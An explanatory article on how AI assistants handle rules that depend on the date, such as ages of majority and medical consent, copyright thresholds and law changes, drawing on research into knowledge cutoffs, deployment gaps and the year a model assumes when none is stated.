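# How AI systems should apply time-dependent rules when unsure of the current date

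## Rules that depend on the date, and what a model knows about time

A time-dependent rule is one whose correct application depends on today's date or the date of some event. Laws take effect and expire, copyright runs out, people come of age, and return periods lapse. Users ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about these rules, and the companies that run the assistants write some such rules into the assistants' instructions. Either way, the assistant needs a date. The underlying language model has no clock, and the text it learned from ends months or years before the conversation.

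A user might mention being born in September 2008. Where adulthood begins at 18, this user was a minor in August 2026 and an adult by October. Whether the user was an adult during September depended on the day of birth, which the user didn't give. In Alabama, people stop being legal minors at 19 under the state code, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Alabama Statutes*, so the same user remains a minor there until September 2027.

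Assistants treat users differently before and after that birthday. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, ChatGPT turns off its teen protections by default and ends any parental-controls connection once it identifies an account holder as 18 or older. OpenAI also has separate principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the standing instructions for one of the company's Claude models, define a minor as anyone under 18 anywhere, plus anyone older who counts as a minor in their own region. Under that definition, the Alabama user remains a minor for an extra year. A company can check a user's age in its account software, but a model that sees only a birth month in a chat has to calculate the age itself, which requires knowing the current date.

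### Five kinds of time-dependent rule

The rules differ in which dates a person or a model needs in order to apply them.

1. *A start date.* The rule exists but binds nobody until a certain day. Alabama's governor signed a law in February 2026 that requires parental consent before minors download apps, as reported in Alabama Political Reporter's *Gov. Ivey signs App Store Accountability Act into law* (2026). It takes effect in 2027, according to 1819 News. Someone who asks in December 2026 whether app stores in Alabama must already obtain that consent should hear "not yet", even though headlines about the signing are ten months old.
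2. *An end date.* A discount code that runs out on Friday is the everyday case, and there the end date comes with the rule. Other restrictions end because somebody later decides to end them. The US export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two of its models in June 2026 ended that way on June 30, according to a notice quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). A model can learn a scheduled expiry in training. It cannot learn of a repeal that comes after its training text ends.
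3. *A moving threshold.* This is a limit that shifts with the calendar. Anthropic's instructions allow Claude to reproduce song lyrics and poems "first published before 1929". US copyright in works of that age lasts 95 years and lapses at the end of a calendar year, so the line moves forward every January 1. "Before 1929" was correct in 2024; in 2026 the line is 1931. If Anthropic meant the year to follow US copyright, it has fallen two years behind, though on the cautious side: Claude declines some poems it could print.
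4. *An elapsed period.* Here one needs the date of an event and today's date. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for up to 30 days and then deletes it in nearly all cases, as Samaa TV reported, so whether a given conversation still exists depends on when it took place. A shop's 30-day return policy works the same way.
5. *The version in force when an event happened.* Until the end of September 2025, young people in Alabama could agree to their own medical, dental or mental health care once they were 14. On October 1 the state raised that age to 16, according to ALBME's *Medical Age of Consent in Alabama Raised Effective Oct. 1*, a notice from the state's medical licensing board. A 15-year-old who agreed to dental work alone in September 2025 falls under the old age, and one who did so that November falls under the new one. Today's date plays no part. What counts is the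 as-of date, the date whose law or facts govern the question.

Some rules fit more than one description. A minimum age of 18 is an elapsed period if one counts forward from the birth date. It is a moving threshold if one counts back from today, as a shop does when it posts the latest birth date that allows a customer to buy alcohol.

Elapsed periods can also be very short, and models handle these badly. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations where they could call tools, such as a lookup service, and where real time passed between messages. The models often failed to take that time into account, with some relying too much on earlier information and others too little. So an assistant can know the date and still misapply a rule that depends on how many minutes or hours have passed.

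### From training to retirement

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection. OpenAI, for example, trained its gpt-oss models on trillions of tokens, which are words and pieces of words. Post-training then turns the model into a usable assistant, as Anthropic (2026) describes for its Claude 5.5 models. After release, people use the model for months or years while its stored knowledge stays the same.

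According to *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), continual retraining is often impractical for large models, and new material can impair what a model learned before, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers therefore make major updates rarely, and each release has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The time between the cutoff and the moment of use is the deployment gap.

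Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the model's training cutoff as June 2026, its release date as September 1, 2026, and its earliest retirement date as September 1, 2027. The gap between the cutoff and the current date was therefore two months at release and will reach at least fourteen months by retirement. The gap is larger for older models. In June 2026, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* still listed Claude Opus 3, which has data up to August 2023.

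| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Moment of use | Deployment gap, counted from the end of the cutoff month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | Release, September 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | Earliest retirement, September 2027 | 14 months |
| gpt-oss | June 2024 | Release, August 2025 | 13 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | Still on offer, September 2026 | 18 months |
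| Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 | Still listed, June 2026 | at least 33 months |

The gpt-oss row shows that a model can be more than a year out of date on the day it is released. Because anyone can download gpt-oss and keep running it, its gap has no upper limit.

A model's knowledge cutoff is less precise than a single month suggests. Anthropic distinguishes the training data cutoff, when the training text ends, from the reliable knowledge cutoff, the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these are July 2025 and January 2025. If a law changed between those dates, the training text may include only a few mentions of the change but years of pages about the old version. Pęzik and colleagues found that measured cutoffs can differ from announced ones by months or even years.

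The prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, may contain a current date, called the stated date. Without one, the model still behaves as if it were some particular time, called its assumed date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that models which had gone through supervised fine-tuning, a form of post-training on example answers, settled on a year within one year of their training cutoff. An assumed date near the cutoff can still produce the wrong age for the person born in September 2008. A model that treats June 2026 as the present calculates an age of 17. If someone asks it that December, the arithmetic is correct but the answer is wrong, because the birthday has passed.

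### Where a date can come from

An assistant can get today's date from the system prompt, a tool, a search result, a file, the user, or inference.

The system prompt is the set of instructions that a company or developer places before a conversation. An older prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Haiku 4.5 includes, near the top, the words "The current date is", followed by a slot for software to fill. The format OpenAI designed for gpt-oss puts the knowledge cutoff and the current date on adjacent lines, with sample values of June 2024 and June 28, 2025, so a model can subtract one from the other to find its deployment gap.

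Models are not always given the date, though. In October 2026, Anthropic's *System prompts* said that its web and mobile apps supply the current date in the system prompt, and that updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products. By late November the page no longer mentioned the date, so it is unclear whether the apps still supply it. A provider can also insert a date where developers do not see it. When Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API, it gave the correct date although he had not supplied one.

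A date stated in the prompt can also be out of date. In the code that builds gpt-oss prompts, OpenAI labels the date field as the date the conversation started. If someone reopens a chat three weeks later, the prompt may still give the old date unless the developer's software updates it.

A tool that reads the computer's clock avoids this problem if the model calls it. Web search can supply both a date and newer facts, and OpenAI recommends it to developers to cover the period since training. But assistants do not search for every question. Columbia Journalism Review described how automated routing determines when to search, and how a model may wrongly treat its training data as sufficient. That error is especially likely with time-dependent rules, because a question about the age of medical consent does not look like a question about the news.

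Dated search results and files mostly give a lower bound on the current date. If a model sees an invoice dated November 3, 2026, today is very likely that date or later, but the model can't tell from the invoice how much later.

Users can tell the model what day it is. They are usually right, though a user who wants to pass for an adult has a reason to give a false date. Anthropic's instructions on lyrics cover a related case, in which Claude should rely on its own knowledge of when a work was published, not on the user's claim, and decline when unsure. That is sensible for publication dates, which appear in the training text. It would be a bad policy for today's date, because the user can check a calendar that the model can't see.

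When all of these are missing, the model can still estimate the date from its training cutoff and from how long models usually stay in use.

### Three unknowns

Three questions are easy to confuse but have separate answers: what today's date is, when the model's knowledge ends, and whether the rule has changed since its knowledge ends.

Developers reported in *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that a built-in prompt gave GPT-5.4 the current date but an incorrect knowledge cutoff of June 2024. The model repeated that cutoff and would not reliably state later facts. Yet one participant had obtained news from as late as June 2025 without web search. These are a few users' observations, not a controlled test, but they suggest that the model was leaving out about a year of what it had learned, which would include any change in the law during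 that year.

Leaving out the cutoff also causes problems. In an older thread, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a reply on the company's behalf said it adds a cutoff sentence for GPT-4o mini because, without one, the model has no information about where its knowledge ends and makes more mistakes about the past year's events.

A model can have the correct date and cutoff and still apply a superseded rule, one that has been replaced or repealed. Suppose the system prompt correctly gives the date as December 5, 2026, and a parent in Alabama asks whether their 15-year-old can agree to a dental filling without them. The model's reliable knowledge ends in February 2025, as Claude Haiku 4.5's does. Alabama's age of consent for such treatment was 14 at that time, so the model may well answer yes. Since October 1, 2025, the answer has generally been no, with exceptions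 including emergencies and some minors who live independently.

The date and the cutoff together give the length of the period in which the model could have missed a change, here 21 months. That gap is a good reason to check the rule, but it doesn't show whether the rule has changed. Checking can also fail. In May 2026, a page from USLegal, a legal-information site, still gave Alabama's age as 14, so a search that stopped there would have confirmed the mistake. The medical board's notice, which includes the effective date, would have corrected it.

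Pęzik and colleagues found a similar failure when testing Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it indirectly whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in manufacturing workers called for intervention. The model answered from older, less protective US workplace standards. It did not mention a limit that, by their account, the EU had set at exactly that level in February 2024, some months after the model's knowledge appears to end. The example is ambiguous because an EU limit does not bind an American factory, so the error may have been as much about place as about time. More worryingly, the model gave no sign that its information might be out of date. Including the correct date in the prompt could have led it to add a warning, but could not have supplied the new limit.

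## Measuring where a model's knowledge ends

Many AI companies announce a knowledge cutoff for their models, usually as a single month. Researchers test those dates by checking which facts a model can recall, or which version of a text it predicts best. These tests give an effective cutoff, the date up to which the model demonstrably knows a given subject. The effective cutoff is often earlier than the announced one, sometimes by years. It also differs between subjects, and nobody announces it for each one. Whether an assistant knows about a law that changed last year depends on its effective cutoff for that area of law.

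### Early work on temporal drift

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how language models age by training pairs of models on equal amounts of text. In each pair, one model's text ended in September 2017, while the other's included material from 2018 and 2019, the years the test articles came from. Both models then predicted the same test articles word by word.

The score was perplexity, which measures how much a text surprises a model. For a text of $N$ words it is

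$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model was about as unsure as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely words.

On the largest news collection, the outdated model scored 16% worse than the up-to-date one (21.3 versus 18.4, where lower is better). The gap widened over the two test years, fastest for names and numbers. A model 60% larger got worse at about the same rate, and by late 2019 a smaller model trained on recent text outperformed it.

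The same researchers also tested question answering. Models that had to name office-holders from memory became less accurate as their training text got older. But when the prompt included the news article containing the answer, a model trained through 2008 did exactly as well on 2009 news as one trained through 2009. So an outdated model can still read a current statute if someone gives it the text.

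*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) examines facts that change over time. LeBron James may play for the Cavaliers in one training article and the Lakers in another, and ordinary training ignores the articles' dates. The researchers put a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each training text. When asked who headed the British government in 2011, a model trained without prefixes answered Theresa May, while the one trained with them correctly answered David Cameron.

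The overall gain was modest, and no model could name facts that changed after its training ended. But the prefixes did improve the model's confidence, which fell more quickly for facts that had changed before, such as which team an athlete plays for. An assistant likewise needs to be less confident about a tax threshold, which has probably changed by now, than about the age of majority, which probably hasn't.

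Both papers are dated, since their models were small by current standards and were not chat models. Researchers have continued to train models with timestamps, as in *TiMoE* (2025), and others have tested later chat models. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) found that supplied text can also hurt accuracy. They asked five models about a past date while showing them a passage about a later state of affairs, and scores fell by 48% on average. A page with today's law can therefore mislead a model asked about last year's law.

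### Dating a model by the text it predicts best

In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues used perplexity to work out which version of a source a model had mostly learned from.

1. Take 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages and download each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Measure the model's perplexity on the opening of every version.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the scores and average the rest.
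4. Find the month with the lowest average. That is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

If a page was updated in 2021 to name a new minister, but the model was trained mostly on the 2019 version, it predicts the old wording better. A single page is weak evidence, but across thousands of pages, prediction error usually dips clearly near the date of the versions the model was mostly trained on.

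Pythia and GPT-J were trained on a collection that included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia and, as expected, their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia text from that month. RedPajama's training data included a March 2023 copy, but its perplexity was lowest on text from mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

The training data for these models was public, so Cheng and colleagues could search it for the cause. They found two.

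The first is old pages in new web crawls. Many developers train on Common Crawl, a series of snapshots of the web. A snapshot from 2023 can include pages last updated in 2016 that were still online. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023. The same could happen with a law. The USLegal page still gave Alabama's old age of medical consent in May 2026, so a crawler that visited that month would have saved a superseded rule under a new date.

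The second is imperfect removal of duplicates. Developers try to delete repeated text, but copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers remain. The training data can therefore contain many copies of an old version of an article but typically only one of the newest. The training data for one Falcon model excluded Wikipedia's own site but still included copies from other sites, and that model matched Wikipedia as of about January 2020.

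Stricter deletion of duplicates can make things worse, though. Pythia's sharp dip occurred because the March 2020 Wikipedia was deliberately included three times in its training data. When developers removed those extra copies along with the other duplicates, the model's effective cutoff moved earlier. The effective cutoff depends on how much of the training text describes the new situation compared with the old one. A developer who wants a model to know the current version of a law may have to deliberately repeat it in the training data.

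The researchers tested the method on heavily edited Wikipedia pages, not statutes, so their results may not carry over to law. Their legal example, a person who takes tax advice from a model with an outdated tax code, is hypothetical. The test also requires access to a model's word probabilities, which companies often withhold. The researchers tried some closed models, but Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) quotes Marone saying they could not verify those results. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* later repeated the measurement on five more models to compare it with estimates from verb tense.

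### Asking about the news

LLMLagBench, the test by Pęzik and colleagues, needs only a model's answers, so it works on closed models too. The researchers drew questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025 and kept 1,713, about seven a week, whose answers nobody could have known beforehand. One question was who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. The researchers instructed models not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if they didn't know.

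Another model, DeepSeek-V3, graded each answer from 0 to 2, and its grades agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The researchers then used an algorithm to look for dates when the average grade shifted. They counted refusals separately because a model may decline a question it could have answered.

They tested 35 models. These six show the range of results:

| Model | Announced cutoff | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Dates at which its score dropped |
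|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | mid-2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

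Asking a model for its cutoff is a poor way to find out when its knowledge ends. Grok 4's answer was about a year too early, and gpt-oss's was almost three years too early. Announced cutoffs were more accurate, but gpt-oss's was still most of a year later than the point where its knowledge of the news dropped.

Claude Sonnet 4's average grade dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 after February 2023 and then to 0.05 after December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its main training text may have ended in early 2023, with more selective additions afterwards. That's possible, but twelve of the 35 models, from nine companies, also show their first drop in February 2023. It seems unlikely that nine companies all stopped collecting text at the same time. Harder questions after that month, or a change in what was available on the web, would explain the coincidence better. The final drops are more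 trustworthy because they differ between models and often fall close to the announced dates.

Llama 3.1 70B answered the blood-lead question from outdated US workplace standards without any warning, yet it declined 86% of the LLMLagBench questions dated after its final drop. Those questions named a recent event and the prompt invited the model to admit ignorance, whereas a question about whether a worker's blood lead level calls for intervention gives neither cue. A model can be properly cautious about news and still give an old exposure limit as if it were current, so a good refusal rate on a news test is weak evidence of how it will handle rules.

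### Where the decline begins

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on 9,000 multiple-choice questions about Chinese and US finance, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. It also tested four older models that could not have known the answers. These scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and their scores declined slightly, much less than those of the newer models they were compared with. This comparison checks whether the later questions were harder, which LLMLagBench does not do.

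The researchers fit a curve to each model's monthly accuracy to find the last month before the decline starts and the first month at the bottom. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the bottom is June 2026, the same month as its announced cutoff. But the decline began in October 2025, so accuracy fell across about eight months before the cutoff.

Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy bottomed out in February 2025, the date Anthropic gives as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff, although its training data runs to July 2025. This estimate is uncertain because accuracy fell only from 37% to 27%, and when the researchers resampled the questions, the date ranged from July 2024 to April 2025.

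A model's knowledge can also extend slightly past its announced cutoff. GPT-6 Astra's cutoff is April 30, 2026, so one would expect its accuracy to bottom out in May, but it did so in June. The end point also varies by subject. Haiku 5.5's accuracy bottomed out in March 2026 on market movements and in August on economics and policy. August is after its training data ends, so either some of those questions were guessable or the estimate is a little off.

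These tests define an effective cutoff differently. Cheng and colleagues look for the version a model matches best, and Li and colleagues look for the month when its knowledge has fallen to a low level. *HindsightBench* (2026) uses the last month in which recall stays above 0.1. The last two definitions give late dates by design. The start of the decline is more useful to someone relying on a rule, because that is when the model begins to miss changes.

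A model that has learned of a change may still not use it. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which redrew the map of local units. Many models knew about the reform when a question named it, but most still answered from the old map when simply asked about a place. The paper warns that questions that don't mention the reform would make models seem not to know about it, while questions that name it would overstate how good an answer a user with an old address would get. A model could easily do the same with law, describing an amendment correctly when asked about it but applying the old rule when someone describes their situation.

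### A wrong cutoff in the prompt

Developers reported that a built-in prompt for GPT-5.4 gave the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2024. OpenAI's developer page for the model, *GPT-5.4*, lists the cutoff as August 31, 2025. If the reports are right, the date in the prompt was 14 months too early.

Someone who replied to the thread reproduced the behaviour, cited the August 2025 date, and promised to raise the problem with "the team". That wording suggests they work at OpenAI, but they didn't identify themselves, and no explanation followed.

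Users in a May 2026 thread called *Stealth Model Swap?* then reported that GPT-5.5 also gave June 2024 as its cutoff, while the documentation said December 1, 2025. One user asked it for the latest news on the war in Ukraine without web search, and its answer covered events only up to late June 2024. Another suspected that OpenAI was secretly running an older model.

This time, someone signing as "Mark G." replied that "we've reached out to our internal team" and listed three possible causes: an outdated answer about the cutoff, routing to a different model, or an inconsistency in the documentation or interface. The thread contains no later answer from OpenAI. Nobody in either thread ran the obvious experiment of changing only the cutoff line.

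In controlled tests, *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that a line stating a fixed knowledge cutoff in the prompt format of Llama models contributes to date-related refusals, though four other model families with a similar line showed no significant loss of accuracy. Stating an earlier cutoff also does not reliably suppress what a model knows. When Gao and colleagues tried this on models that didn't reason step by step, in an experiment cited in *ViAdminShift*, it worked only about 19% of the time for knowledge with a causal link to a later event. A wrong cutoff can therefore leave a model silent about some later facts while it relies on others.

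### What a model can infer from its cutoff

A cutoff date stated in the prompt is evidence about the model's knowledge, but it may be wrong. Even if it is correct, the model may not know everything up to that date.

A stated cutoff that is too early can lead a model to leave out a rule change it learned in training and give the old rule instead. A less serious effect is unnecessary searching and warning. On March 5, 2026, the date of OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the documented cutoff was six months old, but a model given June 2024 as its cutoff would have calculated a gap of about 20 months and searched and warned more than it needed to. A model that recalls a specific, dated change from after its stated cutoff should treat that cutoff as probably wrong for that subject. It should tell the user about the change and confirm it if it can, because models also invent events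 from after their training.

Even with a correct cutoff date, a model can overestimate how well its training text covers the final months. If the cutoff is June 2026 and the model recalls no change to a rule, it may infer that the rule was still unchanged in June. That inference is weak because people keep writing about a new law for years after it passes. Training text that ends in June includes only the first few weeks of writing about a law passed in May.

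Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let $c$ be the chance that a rule changed in some period, and $r$ the chance that the model would remember the change if it had happened. If the model remembers no change, the chance that there was one anyway is

$$\frac{c(1-r)}{c(1-r)+(1-c)}$$

Suppose $c$ is 10%. For a period well before the cutoff, $r$ might be 90%, and the chance of a missed change is about 1%. For the last months before the cutoff, $r$ might be only 30%, and the chance rises to about 7%. These values are invented, but the pattern holds for any others. When a model is less likely to have learned of a change, its failure to report one is weaker evidence that nothing changed.

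Alabama's new age of medical consent took effect in October 2025, the month when Haiku 5.5's financial knowledge starts to thin out. The model's knowledge of state law may well thin out differently, but it could still lack this change, even though the change came eight months before the announced cutoff. A model should check the current version of rules like this one, even on the day the model is released.

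## The year a model assumes when nobody states it

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Suze van Adrichem, Aditi Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University used two tests to find the year a model assumes when its prompt has no date. One test looks at the verb tense the model uses for different years, and the other asks the model what year it is. In fine-tuned models the two tests give similar years, but the results can differ once somebody states a date. When the researchers told one small model that the year was 2041, it repeated 2041 when asked, but its verbs still switched from past to future at 2024.

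### Reading the year from verb tense

The tense test prompts a model with phrases such as "In 1960 there" and measures the probabilities of the next word. A sensible next word is "was" or "were" when the year is 1960 and "will" when it is 2060. The year at which a model switches from past to future tense is its associative current year.

More exactly, for each year $y$, let $p_y(\text{past})$ be the total probability of "was" and "were", and $p_y(\text{future})$ that of "is", "are" and "will". The associative current year is the first year in the tested range for which

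$$p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{future})$$

The test counts the present tense towards the future because "In 2025 there is" could continue with an election that hasn't happened yet. The five words it counts cover over 90% of the probability on average, so it ignores very little of what a model might write.

The researchers ran the test on 13 base models, which have gone through pretraining but not post-training. The associative year differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years, although OLMo2-7B then switched tense at January 2029, five years too late. The pattern also held in sentences where the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019".

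The perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues missed the same cutoffs by 2.71 years on average, but it estimates which version of a text a model mostly learned from. RedPajama's training data ended in June 2023. The model's verbs switched tense at 2021, whereas the perplexity method gave mid-2019. The tense test is better at finding when the training text ends, but the 2019 figure is probably more relevant to how old a model's version of a law might be.

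The associative year seems to come from how often past and future verbs follow each year in the training text. Ai2 trained its OLMo2 models in two stages and published the data, so van Adrichem and colleagues could count the verbs that followed "In [year] there" in a large sample from each stage. Future verbs began to outnumber past ones at 2020 in the first-stage sample and at 2024 in the second. The two models' associative years also moved later, from 2021 and 2022 after the first stage to 2023 and 2024 after the second.

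The researchers also found that in many of OLMo2-7B's layers, a single direction in the activations at the last token of the year controls the tense of the predicted verb. When they copied the value along that direction from a sentence about a future year into a sentence about a past one, the predicted verb changed to match the future year. Copying the value along a random direction did not have this effect.

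### Asking for the year

A model's declarative current year is its average answer, rounded to a whole year, to ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?" Base models get versions of these prompts that they can continue, such as "Today, the year is".

Before fine-tuning, OLMo2's average answer ranged from 2011 to 2016, depending on the model's size and training stage, even though its training text ran to 2023. At one stage, the smaller model, OLMo2-1B, gave answers with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten prompts. The models gave their chosen year a probability of only about 5%. After supervised fine-tuning, both sizes answered 2023 regardless of the prompt's wording, with a probability of 50% to 60%.

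There are two plausible reasons for this change. Fine-tuning might teach a model to answer questions consistently, or the years in the example answers might tell it what to answer. To separate these, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo2-1B again on altered data:

- **Unaltered data.** The model answered 2023, the most common year in the examples.
- **No years.** The researchers deleted every example containing a number of 1000 or more, about a quarter of the data. The model now answered 2021 consistently, but with a probability of only 19%.
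- **Shifted years.** They added a constant to every four-digit number, making eight models with offsets from −35 to +200. Seven gave exactly the shifted year, such as 1988 or 2223. The eighth answered 2030 instead of 2029.

So fine-tuning makes the model's answer consistent even when the examples contain no years, and any years they do contain determine which year it gives. The answer is therefore weak evidence of how much the model knows. A developer could fine-tune an old base model on examples full of "2026", and it would answer 2026 while knowing almost nothing about that year's laws.

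### Attempts to change the year

Van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to move both years to a target. The simplest method was a system prompt reading "The current year is", followed by one of 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. They had fine-tuned one version of OLMo2-1B with a prompt of this kind. It gave the target year 94.6% of the time when asked, but its associative year matched only 1.7% of the time. A version without that preparation managed 50.7% and 1.4%. (In a later comparison across models, the paper gives slightly different figures for both versions, such as 94.0% and 2.0% for the prepared one.)

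The researchers also tested their models fine-tuned on shifted years, as well as weight editing, which directly changes a few of a trained model's internal numbers to rewrite a particular association. The table shows six of the eight targets used to compare all the methods. Each cell gives the declarative year, then the associative year.

| Target | System prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Weight edit aimed at tense |
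|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2022 / 2223 |

The 1.7% figure is less serious for ordinary use than it sounds, because most of the 351 targets are decades or centuries from the cutoff, while an assistant in use has to cover a gap of perhaps one to three years. With a system prompt, the associative year ranged from 2019 to 2030, and it matched the target when the target was 2029. So a stated date may have some influence close to the cutoff, where it matters most, but an average over 351 years can't show how much.

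Fine-tuning on shifted years appears to work for 2041, but that result is misleading. The researchers also scored how well each model chose the tense across all the years $Y$ from 1900 to 2250:

$$-\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\log p_y(\text{correct tense})$$

Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave both tenses 50% would score about 0.69. The model aimed at 2041 scored 1.24 and the one aimed at 2058 scored 1.52. Both models switched tense at roughly the right year, but over the whole range they scored worse than the 50% baseline.

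Weight editing could move either year, but neither kind of edit moved both. Edits aimed at the tense brought the associative year within six years of all eight targets and left the declarative year at 2022 or 2023. Edits aimed at the declarative year hit all eight targets and left the associative year between 2020 and 2023. A next step would be to apply both kinds of edit to one model.

One likely reason is that the model computes the year implied by its tense differently from the year it gives when asked directly. The researchers switched off parts of OLMo2-7B and found that its choice of tense depended mainly on the tokens of the year itself. For direct questions, the parts that mattered changed with the wording, with no consistent pattern.

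Prompting was more successful in some other models. The researchers tried nine from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families, with the same 351 targets:

| Model | Declarative year correct | Associative year correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

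Two of these models did better on tense than on the direct question, and Qwen3.5 27B got the tense right for more than half the targets. So not every model fails almost completely, as OLMo2-1B did, and size doesn't predict the result. Still, a model that correctly answers "What year is it?" may not use the matching tense. The largest model tested has 27 billion parameters, and the study includes no closed commercial assistants, so it is unclear how far these results apply to ChatGPT or Claude.

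Another approach is to push a model's internal activations in a chosen direction while it runs. *Time Travel Engine* (2026) uses this to steer models towards historical eras, such as those of Old or Middle English. Shifting a model's assumed year from 2023 to 2026 would need much finer control.

### From verb tense to rules

The Stanford results suggest that a model could make mistakes even when its prompt contains the correct date. Suppose a model's associative year is 2023, and its prompt gives the date as December 2026. It might correctly repeat that date and then write that Alabama's age of medical consent "will rise to 16 in October 2025". A parent could conclude from this that the lower age still applies.

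However, van Adrichem and colleagues measured verb tense, not whether a model applies the right rule. A model could use the wrong tense and still correctly tell the parent that a 15-year-old needs consent, or it could use the right tense and give the age from the old rule.

The facts a model gives do not reliably match its associative year either. The researchers asked OLMo2 for the latest instance of 18 recurring events, such as the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was current in 2023 for only 4% of prompts, and a real but older answer for 81%. So a model can use the present tense for 2023 and still give facts from an earlier year.

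Fine-tuning can move that earlier year forward. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) built about 20,000 questions whose answers had changed repeatedly since 2000. Llama 2 had training data up to September 2022, but its answers fitted 2019 best. The researchers fine-tuned it on question-answer pairs from 2022 that it already had some chance of getting right, without mentioning the year. Its score on the 2022 answers to other questions rose by up to 62%. The training and test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, so the model hadn't just memorised the answers. The gain suggests fine-tuning can teach a model to prefer the newer of two versions it already knows. Llama 2 is old and the questions weren't about law, but questions with changing answers are closer to the problem of superseded rules than verb tense is.

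Users have noticed errors in which models seem to use two different current years. In January 2026, Landymore reported in *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026) that Google's AI Overviews gave the current year as 2026 and next year as 2028. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also denied that 2027 was next year, then corrected themselves. An associative year of 2025 would explain the denial, but so would an arithmetic error.

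In *Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?* (2025), a thread on the Cursor coding tool's forum, a user found that Claude Sonnet 4 kept adding "2024" to its web searches in May 2025. Stating the date seemed to help. *Can we make the agent aware of the current date?* (2025) describes the same problem. This habit could easily lead a model to apply an outdated rule. For example, a search for "Alabama age of medical consent 2024" is likely to return the outdated age, which would give the model a source for the wrong answer.

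However, an old year in a search can have a more ordinary cause, such as a misread instruction. *Fix MCP search tools using outdated dates in date-range parameters*, a note on a code change to the open-source chat program chat-ui, attributes the problem to the program's own prompt, which told models to use the actual year for past events, "not today's year". The models interpreted this as a ban on the current year.

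Models may also fail to assume a current year when a date is incomplete. According to *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December*, a post on the forum LessWrong, several models answered as if "December" without a year could mean any December in history. The author ran few systematic tests and demanded very short answers. Still, a tenant who writes "I signed the lease in December" normally means the most recent December, and the model needs that year to find the as-of date.

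### Failures that an old assumed year can't explain

Two later studies tested whether models act on a date they know. In one example from *Before You Continue* (2026), a patient must stop drinking two hours before an 11:30 appointment for sedation. At 10:05, the patient asks whether to drink a bottle of water in gulps or sips. The model should reply that the patient shouldn't drink it at all. Across many such conversations, 13 models answered 92.4% of direct questions about elapsed time correctly but caught only 30.5% of the rule violations. Claude Opus 5 caught 84.9%, far more than any other model.

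The models answered the question about gulps and sips without checking whether an earlier rule applied. An outdated sense of the year can't be the cause, because most of the conversations included the times the model needed. An assistant could fail in the same way on a question about the age of consent, even if its associative year were correct.

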